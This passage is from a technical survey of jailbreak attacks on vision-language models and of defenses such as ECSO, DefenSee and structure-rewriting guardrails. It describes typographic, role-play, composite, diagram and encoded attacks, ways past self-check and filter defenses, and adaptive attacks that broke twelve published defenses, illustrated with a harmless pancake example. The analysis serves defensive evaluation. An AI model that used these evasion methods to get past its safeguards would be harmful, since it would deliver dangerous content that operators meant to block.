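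Part of the difference comes from the choice of prompts. Nearly a quarter contained strings that GCG had tuned as text, and those lost most of their effect on GPT-4o and Claude when drawn as pictures. But ordinary jailbreak prompts also did worse as pictures, with success rates falling from 10.1% to 2.2% on GPT-4o and from 42.8% to 21.0% on Claude. The pictures also lacked FigStep's completion task, which had made a large difference in 2023.

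In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested FigStep and three other gradient-free attacks on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Plain requests rarely succeeded on most of the models, even with a harmless picture attached, but the attack images raised the success rate substantially. Simple pixel statistics didn't help detect one of the attacks, a composite of many small pictures, because its tiles were about as complex and compressible as harmless photographs.

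If a defense blocks pixel perturbations but fails against FigStep, anyone with an image editor can bypass it. Stopping FigStep is only weak evidence that a defense is robust, because other attacks may work better, such as the text templates that got past BlueSuffix.

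## ECSO: replacing the image with a caption

Typographic attacks work partly because models learned most of their refusals from text, so one possible defense is to turn the image back into text. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for this, ECSO, in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. It needs no extra training and no second model. The vision-language model checks its own answer and, if it judges the answer harmful, writes a caption of the image and answers again using the caption instead of the image.

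Gou and colleagues started by testing five models on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed questions, each paired with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. With the picture attached, four of the models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without it, all five did so nearly 100% of the time. The language models could therefore still refuse harmful questions after developers connected them to an image encoder, but attaching a picture largely suppressed these refusals.

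### The four steps

Call the image v, the typed question x and the model F.

1. The model answers as usual: ỹ = F(v, x).
2. The model receives the image, the question and its own answer, and says whether the answer is harmful. If it says no, the user gets ỹ and the process ends.
3. If it says yes, the model writes a caption c of the image. The captioning prompt includes the question, so that the caption covers the details that matter for answering it.
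4. The model answers again from c and x alone, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical. The user gets this second answer.

Captioning happens only after the self-check flags an answer. Otherwise, the user gets the model's answer based on the original image, which limits the effect on ordinary users. On three tests of ordinary image questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B flagged between 0.46% and 1.23% of its answers, and its scores barely changed. The highest false-alarm rate was 4.59%, for Qwen-VL-Chat on MM-Vet.

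ECSO also leaves more of the gradient intact than captioning every image would. The first answer and the yes-or-no verdict both depend on the image, so an attacker with the weights could tune the pixels to get a harmful answer and a verdict of "no". Gou and colleagues found the self-check about as accurate without the image, so an operator could leave the image out of the check, cutting the link from pixels to verdict, with little loss of accuracy. Pixel attacks can also target the captioner. One of Qi and colleagues' images made the model write hate speech as its caption, although the model refused in its second answer.

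### Results on MM-SafetyBench

Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on eight topics from MM-SafetyBench. GPT-4 judged the answers, and people checked its verdicts. The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers that were harmless.

| Input | No defense | ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question, no image | 81.9 | – |
| Generated picture | 85.0 | 95.4 |
| Image of text | 48.1 | 90.3 |
| Picture with text | 48.8 | 86.4 |

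The baselines of 48.1% and 48.8% are averages recomputed from the paper's scores for the eight topics. The paper prints 31.7% and 32.1%, but those baselines would give gains of 58.6 and 54.3 points. Gou and colleagues state gains of 42.2 and 37.6 points, which match the recomputed baselines.

With the corrected baselines, ECSO cut harmful answers from 51.9% to 9.7% on images of text and from 51.2% to 13.6% on pictures with text. For the other four models, between 43.9% and 54.0% of answers on pictures with text were harmless without ECSO, and between 78.5% and 85.3% were harmless with it.

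Captioning doesn't explain all of this. With ECSO, LLaVA did better on images of text than it did on typed questions without a defense, which Gou and colleagues attribute to the instruction to be harmless and ethical. On VLSafe, ECSO raised LLaVA's rate of harmless answers by 71.3 points, to 91.8%. When the model saw both the image and the caption in the last step, the rate was 85.6%, so removing the image accounts for only about 6 of the 71 points. Gou and colleagues call the absence of the image the key to safer answers, which seems too strong for VLSafe. They found that removing it had a larger effect on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the image.

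ECSO also can't supply refusals that the language model lacks. MM-SafetyBench has five more topics, covering legal, financial and health advice and two political subjects, on which the models did badly even with typed questions. On pictures with text, ECSO changed the share of harmless answers by at most 1.5 points for four of the five models. For the fifth, InternLM-XComposer, the share rose from 10.7% to 25.0%.

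### What purification removes and what captioning removes

A purifier is meant to keep everything a person would notice in an image. Captioning converts the image to text and discards whatever the captioner doesn't describe, including most of the texture and layout.

Suppose a typographic attack uses a picture with the words "how to make pancakes". A purifier leaves those words in the picture, where the model can still read them. With ECSO, if the self-check flags the model's recipe, the caption will probably say that the image contains the words "how to make pancakes". The language model then receives the forbidden request as text, the form it learned to refuse.

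| Content | After purification | After captioning |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation | Mostly gone | Gone, unless it changes the caption |
| Request written in the image | Still in the image | Repeated as text |
| Recognizable object | Still in the image | Named in words |
| Meaning that depends on the whole scene | Still in the image | Possibly lost |
| Jailbreak in the typed question | Unchanged | Unchanged |

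The second row shows why captioning can stop a typographic attack that should get past a purifier. In one FigStep example from Gou and colleagues, Qwen-VL-Chat's caption repeated the request, and the model refused in its second answer. The caption also started to fill in the empty list, because the captioning prompt included the instruction to complete it. For the third row, they show a drawing of a bomb with a question about how to make "this". The caption named the object, and the model refused.

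### Two ways past ECSO

A harmful answer can reach the user because the self-check passes the first answer, or because the second answer is harmful too. Let h be the share of first answers that are harmful, m the share of those that the self-check misses, and r the share of correctly flagged requests that get a harmful second answer. Ignoring false alarms, the final rate of harmful answers is

h · [m + (1 − m) · r]

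On images of text, h was 51.9% and the final rate was 9.7%, so the part in brackets is about 0.19. To measure the self-check, Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 of LLaVA's answers, half of them harmful. LLaVA judged 95.0% correctly, so it missed at most 10% of the harmful ones. If the same limit held on the benchmark, r was between about 10% and 19%. Even if LLaVA missed the full 10%, nearly half of the remaining harmful answers would have come from the second attempt.

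An attacker may be able to make the self-check miss more harmful answers. The harmless answers in the sample came from ordinary training questions and the harmful ones from two attack benchmarks, so the two kinds were probably easy to tell apart. An attacker could ask for the pancake recipe as a story or as code, and the model might not recognize the answer as a recipe. If the self-check passes that answer, the model never writes a caption.

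*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) measured a similar failure in a text-only model trained to summarize its intended answer and check the summary before replying. The check never passed a harmful summary on plain requests, but it did on 7.99% of requests under PAIR, a search-based attack. ECSO relies on a model without that training, so its self-check could miss more.

The other way past ECSO is to use a caption and a question that each look harmless. For example, the picture might show flour, eggs, milk and a frying pan, and the user might ask what to do with them. The caption would list the items, and no text would mention pancakes. The language model gets the caption and the question together, so it may still infer their combined meaning, but it has no forbidden phrase to react to. Visual role-play and other harmless-looking composites might get past ECSO this way. PolyJailbreak tested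 a search-based attack on ECSO.

ECSO's results on newer models are much weaker than those from 2024. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues found that ECSO cut FigStep's success rate from 28.0% to 18.5% on Qwen3-VL-2B, but only from 15.0% to 14.0% on the 8B model. AdaShield did better on both models in the same experiment. ECSO was more effective against a pixel attack that also put eight examples of harmful answers in the prompt, lowering the attack's success rate on the 8B model from 57.7% to 31.3%.

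Those FigStep results count against the idea that captioning reliably stops typographic attacks. But Zhang, Mistry and colleagues don't report how often the self-check raised a flag, so it's unclear whether the captions didn't help or the model rarely wrote one. A test of ECSO should report that rate. ECSO also lowered the 8B model's average score on ordinary image tasks from 72.1 to 69.7, a larger loss than Gou and colleagues found.

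### When an extra image hurts the attacker

Disguising a harmful request may make it easier to block. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied harmful requests disguised as code-completion tasks or formal logic problems. They sent each disguised request to five commercial models, once as text only and once with an unrelated decoy image, a white strip with a typed sentence about a mountain landscape.

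Each test used the same 100 HarmBench requests. Without a defense, the decoy changed the attack success rate by −9 to +1 points. With ECSO, the decoy made a large difference on four of the five models. These are the success rates with ECSO, in percent.

| Model | Code, text only | Code, decoy | Logic, text only | Logic, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79 | 32 | 67 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68 | 21 | 55 | 26 |
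| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83 | 10 | 59 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 4 | 62 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 41 |

The 1% for Claude comes from Anthropic's filter, which returned empty replies to most of the code prompts. Three other judges scored the same answers and agreed on the direction of the effect, but the judges' absolute rates differed by a factor of two to four.

A blank white image and an ordinary photograph worked about as well as the mountain sentence, so the image's content can't be the main cause. The effect also appeared on three open models run without an outside filter, though it was small on one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

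The likely explanation is that Zhang, Guan and colleagues' implementation of ECSO runs the self-check only if the input includes an image, so adding the decoy turned the defense on. For text alone, the program returns the first answer unchanged. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which appears to report the same tests with slightly different figures, calls ECSO "inert by construction" on text. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the replies with and without ECSO were identical for all 100 prompts.

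An operator could presumably get much of the same protection by running the self-check on every request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues didn't test this, so we can't tell from their results whether the image adds anything beyond triggering the check.

The test setup may also have made ECSO look too strong. In the appendix's worked example, the self-check and the second answer both use the original request in plain English, which the attacker never sent. A deployed system would have only the disguised version, which the model might not recognize as easily.

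Attaching a decoy to every request would make models refuse more harmless ones. On 100 harmless typed requests, refusal rates ranged from 3% to 22% across models, and adding only the decoy raised that range to 20% to 79%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 3% to 62%. By contrast, attaching a picture made older models refuse too little in Gou and colleagues' experiment.

To avoid refusing so many harmless requests, Zhang, Guan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to flag requests that looked disguised, and attached the decoy only to those. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusals of harmless requests stayed at 11%, compared with 77% when every request got a decoy. GPT-4.1 mini flagged nearly all the code prompts, and their success rate fell from 89% to 10%. But it flagged only 12% to 16% of the logic prompts, whose success rate fell from 49% to 42%.

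Zhang, Guan and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on GPT-4o mini, with 50 prompts each. The first replaced the decoy with an image of text telling the model to comply. This raised the success rate of the code prompts from 6% to 24%, still far below the 78% without a defense. Most of the 12 successes were program outlines with no harmful content. The second told the model to begin with a harmless sentence and leave out warnings, and succeeded 8% of the time. Combining the two lowered the rate to 2%, because the pressure to comply led the model to refuse. They did not test ECSO against images containing the disguised request itself.

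The study is good evidence that semantic changes don't always help the attacker. Adding an image to a disguised request made the attack weaker against this version of ECSO, so an attacker could leave the image out. The effect of moving the request into the image depended on the defense. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with no defense, requests disguised as set-theory problems succeeded 54% of the time as text and 34% as images of text. With SAGE, a safety prompt that covered only the typed message, they succeeded 4% of the time as text and 33% as images. A tester therefore can't run one semantic attack and treat it as the worst case.

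### DefenSee: auditing the whole request

ECSO checks an answer after the model has written it, while *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) checks the request first. The system makes one version of the image without its background, and another that separates the areas a vision model focuses on from those it mostly ignores. GPT-4o describes these versions, and a smaller model reads any text in the original image. The protected model then receives the descriptions, the recognized text and the typed question in one prompt. The prompt tells it to act as a security auditor, refusing if the combination could lead to harm and answering otherwise.

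This removes ECSO's dependence on spotting a harmful answer. It might also help when a caption and a question look harmless separately, because the prompt includes an instruction to consider what they imply together.

Wang, Fok and Thing tested DefenSee on all 13 topics of MM-SafetyBench. The table shows attack success rates for images of text, and the share of harmless MM-Vet questions refused across both models. All figures are percentages.

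| Defense | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 39.8 | – |
| ECSO | 41.5 | 36.0 | 3–4 |
| AdaShield, adaptive | 7.2 | 0.1 | 13–28 |
| DefenSee | 1.7 | 0.03 | 12–14 |

ECSO did far worse here than in Gou and colleagues' own test. The five extra topics explain only part of the difference, because on the eight topics Gou and colleagues used, ECSO still only lowered the success rate on MiniGPT-4 from 47.6% to 39.4%.

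The scoring may explain more of the gap between ECSO and DefenSee. Each success rate is the average of GPT-4o's verdicts and a search for refusal phrases. DefenSee's prompt tells the model to refuse with a sentence containing "I cannot", which is on the list of phrases. ECSO's second answer can be harmless without containing any of them, and the phrase search then counts it as a successful attack, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

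The text reader seems to add little. The phrase search alone gave an average success rate for images of text, across the 13 topics, of 3.1% with the reader and 2.9% without it. GPT-4o's descriptions may already have included the words in the images.

DefenSee doesn't audit every request either. It first compares the image and question with small sets of harmful and harmless examples, and skips the audit if the input looks safe enough. Wang, Fok and Thing tuned this step on samples from MM-SafetyBench and on MM-Vet, the benchmarks they also used for their main results, so it may work less well on other inputs. An attack that doesn't resemble the harmful examples might bypass the audit.

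The DefenSee paper tested no pixel perturbations or adaptive attacks. An adaptive tester could try inputs that bypass the audit, or put instructions for the auditor in the image, since DefenSee copies any text it finds there into the auditor's prompt.

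## Visual-RolePlay and images that look harmless

ECSO can fail when the model doesn't recognize its own answer as harmful, which may happen more often if it answers as a fictional character. Role-play was already common in text jailbreaks. *Visual-RolePlay* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2024) moved the character into the image and tested the attack against ECSO.

### A character in the picture

For each request, a language model invents a character willing to help, and an image generator draws that character. The image combines the portrait, a short description of the character and the text of the request. The typed message only asks the target model to answer as the character shown. In the pancake example, the image might show a cook who ignores every rule, with the question about pancakes underneath.

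Visual-RolePlay is a typographic attack with a character added, so text-recognition software could still extract the request from the image. The attacker needs neither gradients nor access to the model's weights.

Ma and colleagues compared Visual-RolePlay with simpler inputs on requests from HarmBench. They paired the typed inputs with a blank image. They counted an answer as a success if one language model rated it harmful and another rated it relevant to the request. The table gives success rates in percent.

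| Model | Typed request | Request drawn in image | FigStep | Typed role-play | Visual-RolePlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 11.7 | 5.4 | 27.4 | 39.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 8.2 | 27.8 | 10.1 | 30.3 |
| OmniLMM | 30.6 | 13.2 | 23.7 | 27.4 | 31.5 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 11.4 | 22.1 | 30.9 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 6.6 | 14.5 | 31.2 | 27.1 | 37.9 |

Visual-RolePlay beat FigStep on every model, but typed role-play with the same character nearly matched Visual-RolePlay on LLaVA and beat it on InternVL. Much of the attack's strength on those models comes from the role-play, which doesn't need an image. Qwen-VL-Chat is the clearest exception. On OmniLMM, the plain typed request did almost as well as the full attack.

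The portrait did make a difference once the rest of the attack was in the image. Averaged over the four open models, the complete image succeeded on 31.8% of requests from RedTeam-2K. Removing the portrait lowered the rate to 23.4%, and replacing it with a portrait of an ordinary person, which contradicted the description, lowered it to 16.6%.

Ma and colleagues also looked for one character that would work for every request. A language model proposed characters over several rounds, building on those that had worked best, so this version is a search-based attack. The character found on LLaVA succeeded 45% of the time on that model, compared with 38% for characters written for each request. On the other three open models, it succeeded between 24.5% and 33% of the time.

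They tried two defenses, ECSO and a system prompt that warned the model about malicious content in the image or text. Neither is a purifier. These are the attack's average success rates on the four open models, in percent.

| Attack | No defense | Warning prompt | ECSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-relevant image | 16.6 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| FigStep | 19.9 | 10.3 | 17.1 |
| Visual-RolePlay | 30.1 | 24.3 | 25.6 |

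The warning stopped about half of the successful FigStep attacks but only a fifth of the role-play ones. ECSO stopped about a seventh of each, so role-play gave the attacker no advantage over FigStep against ECSO. These rates don't show whether ECSO's self-check missed the harmful answers or the captions failed to produce refusals. The paper gives two rates for InternVL without a defense, 28.25% and 24.5%. The table uses the lower one, which may slightly understate how much the defenses helped.

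All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so the numbers are no guide to how current models would respond.

### When no single part contains the request

In a composite, the forbidden meaning arises only when the model combines the parts. For example, the flour, eggs, milk and frying pan from earlier could appear in four separate photographs, with a typed question about the order in which to use them.

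| What the filter checks | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Each photograph | Groceries or a pan |
| The typed question | A question about the order of steps |
| Everything together | A request for a pancake recipe |

Suppose a filter scores the harm of an image v and a text x separately and refuses if the higher score, max(h(v), h(x)), exceeds a threshold. It misses harm that appears only in the joint score h(v, x). Lowering the threshold until a photograph of eggs triggers a refusal would also block questions about omelets.

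*Heuristic-Induced Multimodal Risk Distribution Jailbreak Attack for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) presents HIMRD, which divides a request between the image and the text, then searches over several rounds for a version that leads the model to reassemble it. The paper reports that inside the open model GLM-4V-9B, the split inputs were close to harmless examples at first, but the final versions moved toward harmful ones. If that holds for other models, a detector that examines the combined input inside the model might catch attacks that separate image and text filters miss.

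MML, from *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* (2024), encodes the request in the image and explains in the text how to decode it. It uses four encodings: replacing words, mirroring the image, rotating it, and Base64, a standard way to write data as text. A filter that can't decode the image can't detect the request in it, and the typed message contains only a decoding task.

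VoTA, which Chen and colleagues summarize, arranges harmless images into a story that is harmful as a whole. Checking the images one at a time would miss the story.

### StructBreak: the request as a diagram

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StructBreak*, turn a request into a large flowchart. They reword the request as part of a professional scenario, have a language model divide it into dozens of linked boxes, and ask the target model to analyze the diagram and answer the question in it. They compared these flowcharts with other inputs for the same 100 requests. The table gives success rates in percent, and the average is over six models.

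| Input | Average | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, typed | 27.7 | 33 | 29 |
| Reworded request, typed | 51.7 | 38 | 55 |
| Reworded request with an unrelated photograph | 47.8 | 28 | 37 |
| Reworded request, drawn as text | 53.0 | 42 | 29 |
| FigStep | 53.8 | 38 | 31 |
| Diagram | 92.0 | 95 | 82 |

The diagram added about 39 points over an image of the same rewording written as text, so neither the scenario nor the use of an image can explain the whole result. But none of the comparisons gave the models the diagram as typed text, so some of the gain may come from breaking the request into steps, which an attacker could also do without a picture.

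The test also favored the diagrams because Luo and colleagues had them revised when they failed on test models, and three of the six target models were among these. The diagrams still averaged about 90% success on the other three targets, so the revisions weren't just fitted to particular models. Each input got up to three attempts.

Thirty of the 100 requests asked for legal, financial or health advice, which many people would not consider harmful. Those requests may explain much of the 27.7% success rate for plain requests. Excluding them makes little difference to the success rate for diagrams, which is then about 93% on GPT-5 and 77% on Claude.

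Luo and colleagues think that reading a complex diagram leaves the model less attention for safety. Cutting the diagrams to five boxes or fewer lowered attack success by 30 to 74 points, which fits this theory. But moderate simplification barely changed attack success on most models and raised it by up to 20 points on Claude. A very small diagram may also fail because it states the request more plainly.

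The evidence from inside the models is weaker. In two small models, the diagrams drew attention away from the system prompt, and the models' internal representations of the diagrams had almost nothing in common with the pattern linked to refusal. But the attack succeeded on only 57% of requests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 16% on Llama-3.2-11B. Because these effects also appeared in a model where the attack usually failed, they can't be enough to explain why it works.

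A warning to check the image's purpose before answering lowered the average success rate from 92% to 77%. That test used only 20 requests.

### Separating the image from the wording

Most of these attacks change both the image and the wording, so a high success rate doesn't show which change mattered. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two using 313 harmful requests from another benchmark, StrongREJECT. Their main experiments used CS-DJ, an attack that breaks a request into three written sub-questions and places them in a grid with nine other pictures.

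On GPT-4o, plain requests succeeded 1.3% of the time when typed and 0.0% with an unrelated photograph attached, while CS-DJ succeeded 28.4% of the time. Attaching a picture therefore doesn't by itself explain CS-DJ's higher success rate, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of CS-DJ's image from the effects of dividing the request and adding its own typed instruction.

In a stricter experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the typed instruction, the grid and the sub-questions the same and changed only the nine other pictures. They generated scenes to match each request, then shuffled the scenes among the requests. The two sets of images had the same layout, came from the same generator and were about equally complex. On Qwen3-VL-8B, shuffling lowered the success rate by 11.9 percentage points.

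The shuffled scenes often showed a different type of harm, which might itself have prompted refusals. But when Chen and colleagues shuffled scenes only within a category of harm, the rate still fell by 8.9 points. The rate also fell, from 32.3% to 11.5%, when scored by a judge from outside OpenAI.

This supports only the claim that pictures related to the request help the attack on Qwen3-VL-8B. Shuffling had no statistically significant effect on the other four models. Claude's result is hard to interpret because a filter in Anthropic's interface, rather than the model, blocked 41.5% of the inputs with matching scenes but only about 1% of those with shuffled scenes.

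The study found no evidence for CS-DJ's proposed explanation that visual clutter distracts a model from safety. On Gemma-3-4B, the attack succeeded 46.0% of the time when one picture filled all nine places and 45.4% with nine different pictures. An earlier version of the test left the written sub-questions out of the smaller grids, which made it seem that adding tiles raised success by 46 points. Details that nobody had meant to test also made a difference. On Gemma, the attack succeeded 60% of the time when the pictures had white padding and 41% when they were stretched into squares.

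Two other studies suggest that the form of a request can matter even when its meaning stays the same. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) encoded requests as sequences of visual symbols with a key. The attack succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text cipher.

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) gave models the same English instructions as typed text, as one image of text, and as text spread over several images. They counted any engagement with the harmful request as a success. The table gives the success rates in percent.

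| Model | Typed | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 13 | 37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3 | 72 | 30 |

Splitting the text over several images helped the attacker on GPT-4o and Claude but hurt on Gemini.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

The target model has to decode a disguised request before it can answer it. MML succeeded least often with Base64, which its designers attribute to Base64 being harder to decode. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on two open models. MML's success rate fell from 90% with mirrored images to 41% with Base64 on Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 78% to 39% on GLM-4.1V-Thinking. On Gemma-3-4B, the two encodings worked equally well. MML's results also varied widely between commercial models.

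A low success rate can mean that the model did not understand the request. Broomfield and colleagues found that models understood 2.8% of Welsh or Tamil instructions when they were written in images, compared with 44.8% when they were typed. StructBreak's success rate fell by 44 to 68 points when the text in its diagrams became too small to read. A tester can check for this problem by disguising a harmless request in the same way and seeing whether the model answers it.

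Making an attack harder to notice may also weaken it. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, make a theoretical argument for this, based on a result called Fano's inequality. Let X be the harmful answer that the attacker wants, out of N possible answers, and let Y be the text and image together. The probability that the model fails to produce X is at least

[H(X) − I(X; Y) − 1] / log₂ N

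Here H(X) is the uncertainty about which answer the attacker wants, and I(X; Y) is how much the input reveals about it, both in bits. With 1,024 equally likely answers, H(X) is 10 bits. If the input reveals 4 of those bits, the attack must fail at least (10 − 4 − 1) / 10 = 50% of the time.

The bound shows that an attacker can't hide the request from the model. Its link to stealth is weaker, because Kao and colleagues measure stealth by whether two regions of an image have similar entropy, or variation in pixel values. Two regions can be equally varied and still spell out the whole request.

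Their experiment modestly supports a trade-off between evading detection and succeeding as an attack. They built a detector that looks for a difference in entropy between parts of an image, and an attack, SAW, that blends lettering into a generated illustration. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on Hades images but only 0.45 to 0.62 on SAW images. On Gemini, SAW succeeded 17% of the time and Hades 25%. Most of that gap came from requests about violence, and both attacks succeeded only about 1% of the time on GPT-4o. SAW had to evade only this one detector, and evading a stronger one could lower its success rate further.

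The judge can also overstate the success of disguised attacks, as Weng and colleagues suspected with FigStep. Role-play adds to the problem because a model can talk like a villain without giving usable instructions. Such an answer might pass both of Ma and colleagues' judges, since it could be harmful in tone and relevant to the request.

Checking the judge against human graders helps only if the humans apply a better standard. Luo and colleagues report 99.7% agreement on 300 StructBreak answers, but their human graders followed the same rules as the judge, including the one that treats legal and financial advice as violations. Chen and colleagues report that a person agreed with the judge on 80% of 250 answers, a sample that deliberately included many borderline cases.

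### Checking the combined request or the answer

Defenders can reply that they don't need to recognize every disguise, because if the protected model can interpret a disguised request, another copy should be able to restate it in plain words. A defense can then check the restated version, whether the original request arrived as a story, a diagram or a set of photographs.

Broomfield and colleagues used this principle to build a defense called the Structure Rewriting Guardrail. A model first rewrites the text and images as one plain English instruction, which the protected model then answers. If the protected model refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, it answers the original input.

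They tested the guardrail on GPT-4o with the two image attacks that had worked best against it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of harmless requests that the system refused. NeMo Guardrails is a widely used system from Nvidia.

| System | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44 | 13 |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 7 | 42 |
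| With Structure Rewriting | 6 | 17 |

This is good evidence that a combined check can work without blocking most unusual inputs, although the harmless set had only 90 requests, each encoded in two ways. Both attacks split written text across images, so the rewriter only had to read and reassemble it. Photographs may be harder to interpret. In the groceries example, the guardrail would work only if the rewriter mentioned pancakes. If it wrote "explain how to use flour, eggs and milk", the protected model would not refuse that text and would go on to answer the original input.

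The rewriter also needs to be at least as capable as the protected model, as Broomfield and colleagues recommend. A smaller, cheaper model might fail to decode an MML image that the protected model can read. For a harmless request, the system runs a model three times, once to rewrite the input, once to answer the rewritten version and once to answer the original.

A filter that checks the model's final answer doesn't need to decode the input, because an answer such as a pancake recipe looks the same however the user asked for it. The quality of the check still matters, as ECSO's small effect on Visual-RolePlay suggests. An attacker can also ask for the answer in disguise. In their tests of text attacks, Broomfield and colleagues had models reply in a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, and a preview version of GPT-4 engaged with 42% of the harmful requests. A filter would have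 to decode such a reply before checking it.

Both kinds of check usually depend on another language model's judgment, so an attacker can try to mislead that model too. Broomfield and colleagues tested their guardrail only with static attacks, in which the attacker couldn't reword a request after a refusal.

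## Twelve language-model defenses retested in 2025

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published language-model defenses with attacks that adapted to the models' replies. The attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more against ten of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. None of the defenses processes images, but the study is direct evidence that an adaptive test doesn't need gradients.

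Two of the defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. An injection succeeds if the model carries out the planted task, which may be as ordinary as sending a message.

### Propose, score, select, update

Each attack repeats four steps:

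1. Propose one or more inputs.
2. Send them to the defended system and score the results.
3. Select the most promising inputs.
4. Update the way the attack makes proposals, then start again.

The loop takes four forms, which differ mainly in how they make proposals.

| Form | Where proposals come from | Used against |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivatives that suggest which words to swap | RPO |
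| Reinforcement learning | A language model that trains on its own scores | RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel |
| Search | A language model that rewrites earlier attempts | The other eight defenses |
| Human | People who revise their own attempts | The same eight |

Reinforcement learning computes gradients only to train the attacker's own model. It needs no gradients from the target, although in these tests its scores relied on the target's output probabilities.

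In the search attack, a second language model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes or no would not show which failed attempts came closer to succeeding. If the goal were a pancake recipe, a flat refusal might get a 1 and a list of ingredients a 5. The search keeps a varied pool of high-scoring attempts to rewrite in the next round.

Scores can also be misleading. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

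### Results for the twelve defenses

| Defense | What it does | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the trusted text | Search | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside material | Search | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
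| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters the input with a classifier | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters the input with a classifier | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters with Google's proprietary detector | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the input with a classifier | Search | 71% |
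| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | over 80% |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and compares the actions | Search | 95% |

The rows aren't comparable because the tests used each defense's own benchmark where possible. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same as without a defense. The MELON figure is for an attacker who knew how the defense worked. Without that knowledge, the search succeeded 76% of the time.

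Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching show the widest gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents do office tasks, a fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, while an adaptive search attack succeeded over 95% of the time. People found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. But the 1% figure appears to come from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted the fixed attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so Spotlighting barely helped there even against a fixed attack.

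The gradient attack GCG succeeded against RPO 96% of the time, almost matching reinforcement learning's 98%. Even so, Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable", because a small change in wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably, and they generally recommend the other three forms of attack. They ran GCG only on RPO, so the study shows that attacks without gradients are enough to break these defenses, but it doesn't show that gradient attacks would have missed the weaknesses.

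Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no GCG attacks, but an attack using reinforcement learning later defeated it. That attack was also adaptive, so its advantage over GCG may not come from dropping gradients.

Gradient attacks on text have since improved. In *Claudini*, a gradient attack designed by an AI agent succeeded 100% of the time on MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. That test only required the model to output one chosen word, so the result isn't comparable with the 96% success rate of the search attack on AgentDojo.

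### Training, filtering and the choice of model

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all train a model on examples of attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while search-based attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of weak attacks also failed, unlike the adversarial training that held up in 2018.

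Many of the injections that got past the filters looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag harmless text. In the search against the filters, the attacker saw each filter's confidence score, which many deployed systems would hide.

The table shows results on AgentDojo for two models, as percentages. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

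| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
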